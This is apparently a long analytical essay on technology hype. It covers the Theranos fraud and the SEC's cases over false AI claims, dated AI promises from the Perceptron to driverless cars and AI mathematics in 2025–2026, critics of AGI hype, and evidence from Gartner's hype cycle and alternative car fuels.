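**"We will be in 900 Walgreens stores by the end of 2015."** Whether a failed forecast is fraudulent depends mainly on whether the speaker believed it and whether she hid facts that undermined it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. A 1995 law protects forecasts that come with warnings, like the one from Celera's parent company, when investors sue a company listed on the stock market. It also generally protects such a company if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Theranos was not listed, and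 the law's protection does not apply to cases brought by prosecutors or the SEC.

If Walgreens had been preparing to open 900 testing centres, the statement would have been lawful even if the plan later collapsed. But Holmes met the chain's executives that month to discuss reducing Theranos to a tenant in their stores, and she did not tell investors. The SEC treated the revenue projections similarly. While investors were reading about revenue of $100 million, Theranos was giving its true revenue to a firm it had hired to value its shares.

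The claim "We make every analyser we use" was either true or false when it was made. To convict someone of fraud over it, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was false, that it was material (important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision) and that the speaker intended to deceive. The SEC can win a civil case on the balance of probabilities, and recklessness is often enough, which is why the SEC repeatedly alleged in its complaint that Holmes "knew, or was reckless in not knowing". The staged demonstrations were strong evidence of intent because faking a test takes deliberate effort.

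Holmes never sold her shares, and she may well have expected her investors to get rich. That helps to explain her conduct but is not a defence. In *Kousisis* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that someone who obtains money through a material lie can be guilty of fraud even if they did not intend the victim to lose anything overall.

### Was Theranos an ordinary start-up that went further?

Some people see Theranos as an extreme case of normal practice. Investors expect founders to promise a revolution, demonstrations often hide unfinished parts, and software companies sell features they have not yet written. Holmes's lawyer told the jury that "failure is not a crime". The software company that invented a partnership with a technology giant also lied about the present, and the analysts who caught it forgave it once the partnership became more or less real. On this view, Holmes did much the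 same thing and was unlucky that her engineers never built what she claimed to have.

Others think that lying about present performance is different in kind. When the SEC announced its charges, its regional director Jina Choi said that founders must tell investors honestly what a technology "can do today", as well as what they hope for it. Investors know that a forecast may be wrong, so they can discount it. They have no reason to discount a report of what a machine already does, and doing so would not have helped Theranos's investors much. An investor who cut the company's claim of 200 tests by a third would still have expected 133, eleven times as many as the Edison could run.

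The second view is more convincing about the conduct itself. The timing also counts against the idea that an honest promise gradually became a lie. According to the SEC, Holmes told Walgreens in 2010, three years before the launch, that the miniLab could already do 90% of a large laboratory's tests.

But the first view may be right about how common such lies are. Investigators look hardest at companies that fail. If a founder lies about a product and the engineers then make it work, nobody has much reason to go through old emails. Holmes's conviction is therefore weak evidence of how many successful founders have done something similar.

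### False claims about using AI

The SEC has since applied the same distinction to companies that claim to use artificial intelligence. Delphia, an investment adviser, advertised that it fed its clients' spending and social media data into an AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it had never used the data or built an algorithm to do so, but it kept making such claims. In March 2024 it agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The claim that the AI could predict winners might have passed as hope or puffery, but the claim that Delphia fed client data into a working system was a statement of fact.

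Presto Automation's case is closer to Theranos's. The company sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Presto also did not disclose that the speech recognition in its early systems belonged to another company. It agreed to stop breaking the law, and the SEC did not fine it.

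These penalties are much lighter than Holmes's prison term. The false claims were narrower than hers, and nobody's medical treatment depended on them. The cases are still useful because both companies had a real business, and the SEC only had to compare claims about a product with what the product did, without deciding whether AI in general was overhyped.

### Over-claims that remain legal

Most of the over-claims in the earlier cases would not count as fraud by comparison, because they were about the future. Kamen staked his reputation on the Segway's success within ten years and seems to have believed in it. Daimler's 2004 launch date for hydrogen cars was poorly supported, but missing it does not prove that the company lied. Fraud requires more than unsupported confidence, usually dishonesty or the concealment of important facts.

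The law can punish an insincere forecast, at least in principle. The quantum physicist who expected a result in ten years but promised it for next year would risk prosecution if he had made that promise to get investors' money. But prosecutors would need evidence of what he privately thought, and few people write that down. They would also need a victim who had relied on the promise. An excited interview that makes a whole field fashionable may influence ministers, students and rival companies, even if no one can trace a particular loss to it.

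Enforcement is also slow. Eight years passed between Holmes's first alleged lies to Walgreens and the SEC's complaint, and another five before she went to prison. A founder who needs money this month may give little weight to a penalty that far away, especially if success would make an investigation unlikely.

Founders who worry about prosecution can often keep a grand claim by presenting it as a prediction. Suppose Holmes had told investors in 2014 that the Edison ran only twelve tests, and unreliably, but that the miniLab would run 200 within two years. The prediction would probably have been legal if she had believed it and hidden nothing important, even though she would have had very little evidence for it.

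## Artificial intelligence and its dated promises, 1958 to 2026

The SEC has penalised companies for false statements about what their AI already did, but most promises about artificial intelligence concern the future, and many name a year. A date lets people check a promise if they agree on what would count as keeping it. People can count hydrogen filling stations, but it is harder to agree on whether a machine can think, drive or do research.

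### The Perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which funded his work, presented the Perceptron to reporters in Washington. It was a design for a machine that would learn to recognise patterns from examples. Nobody had built one yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704, a $2 million computer at the Weather Bureau.

Rosenblatt modelled the perceptron loosely on the brain. Light sensors send signals through randomly drawn connections to a set of association units. In the simplest version, half of these units push towards the answer 1 and half towards 0, and the side with the stronger total wins. Active units on the winning side then gain more strength than those on the losing side, so a similar image is more likely to get the same answer next time. During training, a trainer can force the right answer.

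In the demonstration, the program received squares placed at random on the left or right of a field. It learned to tell the sides apart after thirty or forty examples, and was right in 97 of 100 trials. This was a real achievement, because nobody had given it a rule for left and right. But the task suited the machine well, because it grouped images by how many sensors they had in common, and squares on opposite sides have none in common. The demonstration gave no evidence that it could tell a square from a triangle.

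The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the Perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A first model that could read and write was due in about a year and would cost $100,000. In a second article that week, Rosenblatt said that later Perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He said that recognising print, handwriting and spoken commands was within reach, and that instant translation of speech needed only one more, difficult step. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes the prediction about self-reproducing, conscious brains to Rosenblatt too.

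Rosenblatt's own account, published in his laboratory's magazine that summer, was much more careful about applications (Rosenblatt, 1958). He wrote that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future", that association units would have to become far cheaper, and that the next stage might take two years or ten. He called his ideas about automatic pilots and robot space travellers speculation.

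He was less careful about the machine itself, telling readers they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". His theory predicted that a small Perceptron, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right about 92% of the time on a shape it had seen before and 85% of the time on a new one. Simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions for this version, but it needed a trainer, and without one it ended up giving the same answer to everything. The claim that the machine could do without training depended on a theorem about a modified version, whose simulations were still under way.

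On the evidence of 1958, Rosenblatt overstated what his design could do, though he labelled most of his long-range predictions as forecasts. The list in the *New York Times* was a much greater overstatement, because telling left from right has no bearing on whether a machine could walk or be conscious. The Navy had its own reason to welcome the attention. Marshall Yovits, who managed its funding of the project, later said that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support.

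Rosenblatt expected a working model within a year. The laboratory demonstrated the finished machine, the Mark I, to the press on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's archive listing *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. It filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher still has to train the machine to tell men from women by flicking a switch marked "right" and "wrong". The machine mistook George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman because of his hair.

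Neural networks, the family of programs that grew out of the Perceptron, took decades to do what had been promised. In the late 1980s a team at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten ZIP codes. In 2014 a network recognised faces as well as people do on a standard test. Skype began trials of translated speech the same year, 56 years after Rosenblatt had described translation as one difficult step away. Smithsonian magazine attributes the delay largely to a lack of computing power and data, which graphics chips and the internet eventually supplied.

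Rosenblatt's machines were already struggling with harder tasks by the mid-1960s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved what simple versions of the machine could not do. For years, most of the money went to programs that followed hand-written rules, the rival approach that Minsky and Papert favoured. Papert later acknowledged that they had wanted to stop money and effort from going to misleading projects. Many short histories nevertheless say that Rosenblatt's exaggerations ruined his field.

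The rival approach also attracted hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. He denied saying it. Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot described in the article, thought much of the article was rubbish but valued the notoriety.

Today's language models still learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections. Rosenblatt was therefore right about the general method, though he had little evidence in 1958 that it would achieve so much.

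### Driverless cars

Promises about driverless cars had firmer dates than those about the Perceptron and came from companies with far more money. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, calls driverless cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving as almost a solved problem. Two years later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "we can realize this vision right now".

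| Year | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | Ten years later, Tesla still required its customers to supervise the car |
| 2016 | Musk: a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It made no such trip in 2017 |
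| 2016 | Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals, for taxi services, in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022, suspended in 2023 after an accident; the company gave up in 2024 |
| 2019 | Musk: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with a Tesla employee in every car |

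These companies could have worked out with simple arithmetic that test driving would take years to show their cars were safe. American drivers travel about 92 million miles for every death on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was at least as safe. The distance is about 275 million miles, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of travelling that far without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

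By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven themselves for less than 2 million miles, which was more than anyone else's had. Companies could honestly say that their cars handled ordinary traffic well, but they could not know how the cars would handle rare events. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a dark road. A smooth demonstration drive contains hardly any such events, so it is very weak evidence of safety.

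The dates were therefore over-claims, at least when speakers gave them without qualification. They also helped the companies. From October 2016 Tesla charged buyers several thousand dollars for a "full self-driving" package it had not yet developed, so the expectation brought in money from customers as well as investors. Other carmakers had to show they were keeping up, as they had when Daimler named 2004 as the date for its hydrogen car.

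Waymo eventually made driverless taxis work by opening one carefully mapped area at a time. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported weekly peaks of 250,000 driverless rides in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides in Austin without an employee on board. Paid driverless taxis are now an established service, but only in some cities, and nobody sells a private car that can drive itself everywhere.

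The safety evidence is also much better. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had travelled 127 million miles without a driver, less than half the distance Kalra and Paddock said was needed to compare death rates. But serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Waymo calculates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The company did the calculation itself, but it used crashes that it has to report to the government.

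### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Their makers therefore make broad claims about them, and mathematics is one of the few fields where outsiders can check such claims exactly. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, many of them easy to state and very hard to answer. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks which are still open.

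On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model was superhuman at searching the literature and had "solved" one Erdős problem by finding that someone else had solved it twenty years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes how the claim then grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

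Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had repeated it apologised, according to Nusca's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

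The claim grew much as health claims do between a research paper and a newspaper. Bubeck's post included the qualification, Sellke's kept it in a phrase that was easy to misread, and Weil's omitted it. Weil may have believed what he wrote, but he was describing something that had already happened and could have asked the colleagues who did the work. The correction took days, compared with years at Theranos, because the problems and the old papers were public and the person who knew them best saw the claim.

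Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". According to eWeek, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI's real power in mathematics was speeding up routine work, such as literature searches, rather than solving open problems.

Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model showed that there can be more than he had thought. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human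 mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and related techniques soon solved other important problems.

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved in a few months, and describes the best systems as superhuman at finding such solutions.

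Weil's post was still inaccurate, since GPT-5 had not solved the ten problems when he wrote it. But the false announcement was better evidence of how OpenAI checked its announcements than of how far the technology could go, although the sceptics had used it to judge the technology.

### Counting the failures too

A correct proof of a famous conjecture shows that a model can find one, but learning how often it succeeds, and at what cost, also requires knowing about its failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that counts them. Thomas Bloom, who had corrected Weil, helped design it.

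Adamczewski and Bloom borrow Tao's list of gaps in the evidence from announced successes. Laboratories report the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve, so a laboratory that announces ten solutions could have a success rate of 50% if it tried twenty problems, or 1% if it tried a thousand. Laboratories also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and how much mathematicians helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that laboratories rarely try different models on the same problems.

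For the test, Bloom chose 68 problems, based on their interest and difficulty, from the 652 then open on his website. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. They worked without human help, on a budget of up to $300 per problem. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none.

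That score is consistent with the announcements. The problems were among the most demanding on the list, people had tried and failed to solve them for decades, and a laboratory can spend far more than $300 on a problem it cares about. Solving two on a total budget of about $20,000 would have been astonishing a year earlier. But someone who had read only the announcements would probably have expected a higher score. The test measured the models available in the late summer of 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

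### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month as Weil's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to automate its own work, with an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail". This is a good way to state a bold forecast because it gives dates and admits uncertainty.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.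 The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

These figures are impressive, and a company interested only in publicity would probably not have published the 25%. Whether they describe an intern is a matter of opinion. A human intern who failed at more than half of such tasks might be let go early, but a manager can run a hundred copies of the AI overnight. "Intern" has no agreed definition that an outsider could use to reject the claim of OpenAI, which set the goal, measured the progress and announced the success.

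The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. Suppose the agents completed 23 of 100 fairly easy tasks in March. If the researchers trusted them more by October and added 100 harder tasks, the overall rate could fall even if the agents had improved at everything. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Outsiders would learn more from a fixed set of tasks, attempted by every new model and by some human interns.

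Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to reports cited in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved when it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits, but profits measure what customers will pay, and a company could earn that much from a system with obvious gaps in its abilities.

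The goal for March 2028 would be easier to judge if OpenAI published a test for it now. The test could name the kinds of research the system must do, the budget, and the people outside the company who will assess the results. The US Department of Energy set a target price per kilowatt for its fuel cells, so everyone could see when it missed the target.

### The critics' case

In *The AI Con* (2025), a book attacking AI hype, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a collection of technologies that do not belong together. As with nanotechnology, success with one of these technologies makes claims about the others more believable. People impressed by a chatbot may be more willing to trust a program that ranks job applicants.

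Thais cites developers' claims that AI can detect criminality or political views from a person's face or voice. More computing cannot make such a system work if the face or voice does not contain that information. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that these products work, and regulators and buyers should judge them separately. The results of 2026 have not weakened this part of the critics' case.

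Another part concerns what language models can learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller made their argument with a story about a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without ever seeing the things they are about. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when an islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

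Good evidence supported this view of early models. Thais cites a reasoning test on which the language model BERT did well. Other researchers found that BERT was relying on accidental patterns in the wording of the answers. A company that reported the score as a sign of understanding would have been overclaiming, even though the score was real.

That explanation does not work for a new proof, since there is no existing answer for a model to recognise from its wording. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from a model that reproduces a published solution to one that combines known results in a new way. They point out that combining known results can be legitimate research, and mathematicians do it all the time. A philosopher can still argue that the models do not understand their proofs, but nobody can now use that argument to predict which problems the models will fail to solve.

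Sceptics can also claim more than their evidence supports. In a 2024 paper, Thais suggested that language models might be "of limited practical utility", which OpenAI's figures and the new mathematics now contradict. Thais also wrote, citing a 2019 source, that companies had tested only a handful of prototype driverless vehicles on public roads. By 2024, Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public for more than three years.

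*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that promises of AGI persist because nobody can test them. Ordinary hype usually fades when a product does not arrive, but AGI has no agreed definition, use or delivery date, so its promoters can change any of these and keep the promise alive. The study calls this "deep hype". In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or 2038. Four months later he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In April 2025 the company raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round by any start-up.

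The study also describes how promoters benefit from presenting AGI as both near and far away. Investors have to hurry and governments have no time for slow regulation if it is near, but nobody can complain that it has not arrived if it is far away. This is a fair criticism of many speeches, and an investor who hears such a speech should ask how the speaker defines AGI and when it will arrive.

In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028 at 50%, and that date is still to come. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that what he called powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He listed the abilities it would have, including proving unsolved theorems, which models can now do. Whether they have others on the list, such as outdoing Nobel Prize winners in most fields, is more open to dispute.

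Some of the study's factual claims are also out of date. It calls AGI "not technically feasible" and says that advances towards it "remain theoretical". The results of 2026 show that a general-purpose model can do original work at the highest level in at least one demanding field, which is more than a theoretical advance. They do not settle whether AGI is possible or when it might come.

### Warnings as promotion

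Some critics think that frightening predictions promote AI as effectively as hopeful ones. Bender and Hanna group the two together because both present the technology to the public as immensely powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that warnings of catastrophe let the people building AI pose as its responsible guardians. Imagined disasters also draw attention away from present problems, such as biased systems, lost jobs and the energy that data centres use.

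Altman is the study's main example. In May 2023 he warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI while his company was trying to build it. He had also co-founded Worldcoin, which offered proof of identity and a financial network for a world transformed by AI. He could therefore profit from both the technology he warned about and a proposed remedy for its effects.

The argument works less well for other people the study discusses. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A pause would have stopped OpenAI from developing its next product. Elon Musk, who had funded the institute, may have hoped to catch up with a rival, but most signatories had no AI company to promote.

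Researchers who have left AI companies can give a more personal reply. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

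In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The next month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

These warnings are hard to read as advertisements for the companies. A person who gives up a salary or shares to issue a warning probably believes it, just as an inflated claim is more credible when making it requires a sacrifice. But sincerity does not prove a claim, and Kamen also risked his own money on the Segway. People who leave may gain attention, donations or a new career from their warnings, and a company can benefit from a warning meant as an attack.

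A warning may therefore help to sell AI and still be correct. Intemann calls exaggerating risk "alarmism", but the term applies only if a warning goes beyond the evidence for the danger, whatever the speaker's motives. Motives matter more when listeners cannot examine the evidence themselves, and what the speaker asks for is a useful clue to them. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system, which a large company could have afforded more easily than a new competitor, while Bengio asked the companies' most safety-minded employees to resign.

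## Evidence from many technologies: how often hype disappoints, and whether it helps

People remember Theranos and the Segway because they failed visibly, so cases like these cannot show how often hyped technologies disappoint. If a hundred technologies attract hype and sixty do well, people soon stop thinking of the sixty as hype, while the worst of the other forty become the subject of books and trials. Someone who learned about hype from those books would conclude that it nearly always ends badly. To estimate the real rate, researchers need a list of promising technologies made before the outcomes were known. The consultancy Gartner has published such lists since the 1990s.

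### Gartner's curve and the people who draw it

In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew a curve of how expectations of a new technology change over time. A breakthrough or demonstration, which Gartner calls the "innovation trigger", attracts attention, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". When early products disappoint, expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". The companies that persist learn what the technology is good for, so expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment". Expectations then level off at a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary companies buy the technology.

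Fenn had combined a hump-shaped curve for enthusiasm, which rises and falls, with an S-curve for performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, compare the hype cycle with the older S-curve of adoption, which researchers can measure by counting users. The height of the hype cycle is harder to measure because it sometimes stands for expectations and sometimes for visibility. A scandal raises a technology's visibility but lowers expectations of it.

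Gartner now updates more than a hundred of these charts every year and has placed nearly 2,000 technologies on them. Each technology is a dot, and an analyst is responsible for it. The analysts consider market forecasts, suppliers' briefings, clients' experiences, press coverage and Google search trends, then make what one of them called a "judgment call", which they must defend to their colleagues. Fifty or sixty analysts may argue over one chart, and by one account as many as 400 people can contribute to it.

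Some of their rules have little to do with the technologies. One analyst said that dots never move backwards, because moving one back would mean admitting a mistake. They sometimes do move back, as two dots for AI services did in 2024. Another analyst said that technologies now leave the chart after three years at most, to make room for new ones.

Gartner serves more than 10,000 companies, according to Shi and Herniman, and makes much of its money from subscriptions that include advice from analysts. The full version of one report costs $7,500, according to WHYY's *Believe the hype*. Gartner's Hung LeHong said the buyers were mostly entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. Everyone else can see a one-page summary for free.

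Fenn first meant the curve as a warning to buyers. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's book, describes how it became a guide to timing. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) already offered it as a "scorecard to separate hype from reality" and as a help in deciding when to act. Analysts ask clients whether they are aggressive, moderate or conservative about risk. They may tell an aggressive company to buy early for competitive advantage, and a conservative one to wait unless the technology is transformational. A company can also buy in the trough, when its rivals have lost interest.

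Asking a company how much risk it can bear is useful whether or not the curve is right, but buying in the trough is a good general rule only if technologies usually recover from it.

### Few technologies follow the curve

In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the more than 200 technologies on Gartner's charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and about a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for longer became obsolete before they caught on. He found that only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve roughly as drawn. The technology writer David Gerard quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

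In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover.

These estimates fit together if about half of all the technologies fall into the trough. Out of every hundred, fifty would fall, and of those, thirty would stay down and twenty would complete the cycle. The other fifty would include technologies that spread without a slump and others that never attracted enough interest to have one. This is a rough answer to how often hype disappoints, but it is better than a guess based on famous failures. If it is right, a company that buys in the trough should expect to be wrong more often than right, though buying may still be profitable if the successes are large enough.

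The charts also miss important technologies. According to Gerard, the smartphone first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, having never been at the peak. One Gartner analyst uses it as a cautionary example when training new colleagues.

Gartner's data, however, are a poor basis for testing its curve. Analysts have to put every technology somewhere on the curve, so the chart cannot show that a technology is following a different path. Analysts also cannot move a technology backwards, which makes progress look steadier than it is. A technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, succeeded, been renamed or reached its three-year limit. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies with its reports. They suggest looking for peaks and disappointments within ordinary models of how technologies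 develop, without assuming that every technology has them.

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called the hype cycle a "folk theory" in 2006. A folk theory is a belief that a group shares and acts on because it matches some of the group's experience, though nobody has checked it systematically. According to Bareis and colleagues, Rip's reasons were that the model lacked empirical support, had little theory behind it, and gave claims about the future an appearance of scientific authority.

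A folk theory can still affect what happens. Rip noted that managers read the curve as advice to join a rising hype and leave before the disappointment. If enough investors do that, they will sell at about the same time and bring on the slump they expected. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social influence alone could produce the whole rise, fall and recovery, whatever the state of the technology. A recovery in expectations is therefore weak evidence that a product has improved.

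### Three hypes with different outcomes

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity directly, without using Gartner's charts. They concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot, and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, people may lose faith in one product but still believe in the field or in the need it is supposed to meet.

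The later history of the three technologies is just as varied. Internet telephony became an ordinary way to make a call. Gene therapy had a severe setback in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in an American trial. European regulators approved the West's first gene therapy in 2012, and doctors now use such treatments for several inherited diseases. High-temperature superconductors are ceramics that carry electricity without resistance when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is fairly cheap. Their discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 1987, a year after announcing the first of them, and people began to imagine power grids without losses. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and after almost forty years they have only specialised uses.

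An observer in 2005 might have counted gene therapy and superconductors as failed hypes. Any estimate of how often hype disappoints therefore depends on how long researchers wait before they count. Someone who waits indefinitely can never count a failure, so a fair test needs a deadline, preferably the one the promoters gave.

### The car fuels of 1980 to 2013

Several technologies that compete for the same job make a better comparison than three unrelated ones. For *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation* (Melton, Axsen and Sperling, 2016), five coders read 963 *New York Times* articles about alternatives to petrol cars and marked each statement about a benefit or drawback as positive or negative. Melton and colleagues counted a period as hype if articles became both more numerous and more favourable.

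Attention moved from one fuel to the next, as the table shows. The market shares are for new American cars and light trucks in 2013, or in 2014 for the second wave of plug-in cars. Melton and colleagues gave the verdicts in 2016.

| Technology | Years of hype | Market share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 1988–1989 | 0.0% | Failure |
| Natural gas | 1989–1993 | 0.5% | Failure |
| Plug-in electric | 1993–1995 | 0.5% | Failure |
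| Hydrogen | 1999–2008 | 0.0% | Failure |
| Hybrid | 2003–2010 | 2.9% | Growing |
| Biofuel | 2004–2008 | 12.2% | Mixed |
| Plug-in electric, second wave | From 2008 | 0.7% | Limited |
| Hydrogen, second wave | From 2013 | 0.0% | Failure |

Five of the eight waves count as failures. Biofuel did worse than its 12.2% market share suggests, because those cars could run on a blend with up to 85% ethanol, but most owners filled them with ordinary petrol.

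Governments contributed to these waves. George H. W. Bush proposed rules that would have required 500,000 methanol vehicles by 1996, George W. Bush wanted ethanol from non-food plants to be competitive by 2012, and Barack Obama wanted a million electric cars on the road by 2015. The country missed all three targets. Total American sales of plug-in cars passed a million in 2018, three years after Obama's deadline, but the methanol target was never met.

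The study measures how favourably one newspaper wrote about a technology, not whether its promoters over-claimed, so a wave of praise for a good product would also count as hype. The coders' agreement was only fair to moderate by the usual standard. The study did find similar trends in the amount of coverage in two other national newspapers.

The verdicts are also out of date, since by 2024 plug-in cars made up about a tenth of new car sales in the United States and more than a fifth worldwide. The electric car hype of the early 1990s failed by any reasonable deadline, but the technology eventually came closer than any of its rivals to displacing petrol. Melton and colleagues were right not to judge whether hype had helped or harmed these technologies overall.

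### Losses at start-ups

Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of innovation, examined start-ups' finances instead of newspaper coverage. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Funk (2019) reported that the proportion of American start-ups that were profitable when they went public had fallen to its lowest since the internet bubble of the 1990s, even though start-ups were staying private twice as long. The big ride-hailing companies, including those in China, Singapore and India, lost more than $7 billion in 2018.

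Funk blames extreme hype and investors who were too ready to believe it. One of his examples is a report in which the consultancy McKinsey extrapolated from the apparent success of DeepMind and Nest Labs, two start-ups owned by Google's parent company, to a 10% cut in the energy use of whole countries. Each start-up was losing more than half a billion dollars a year.

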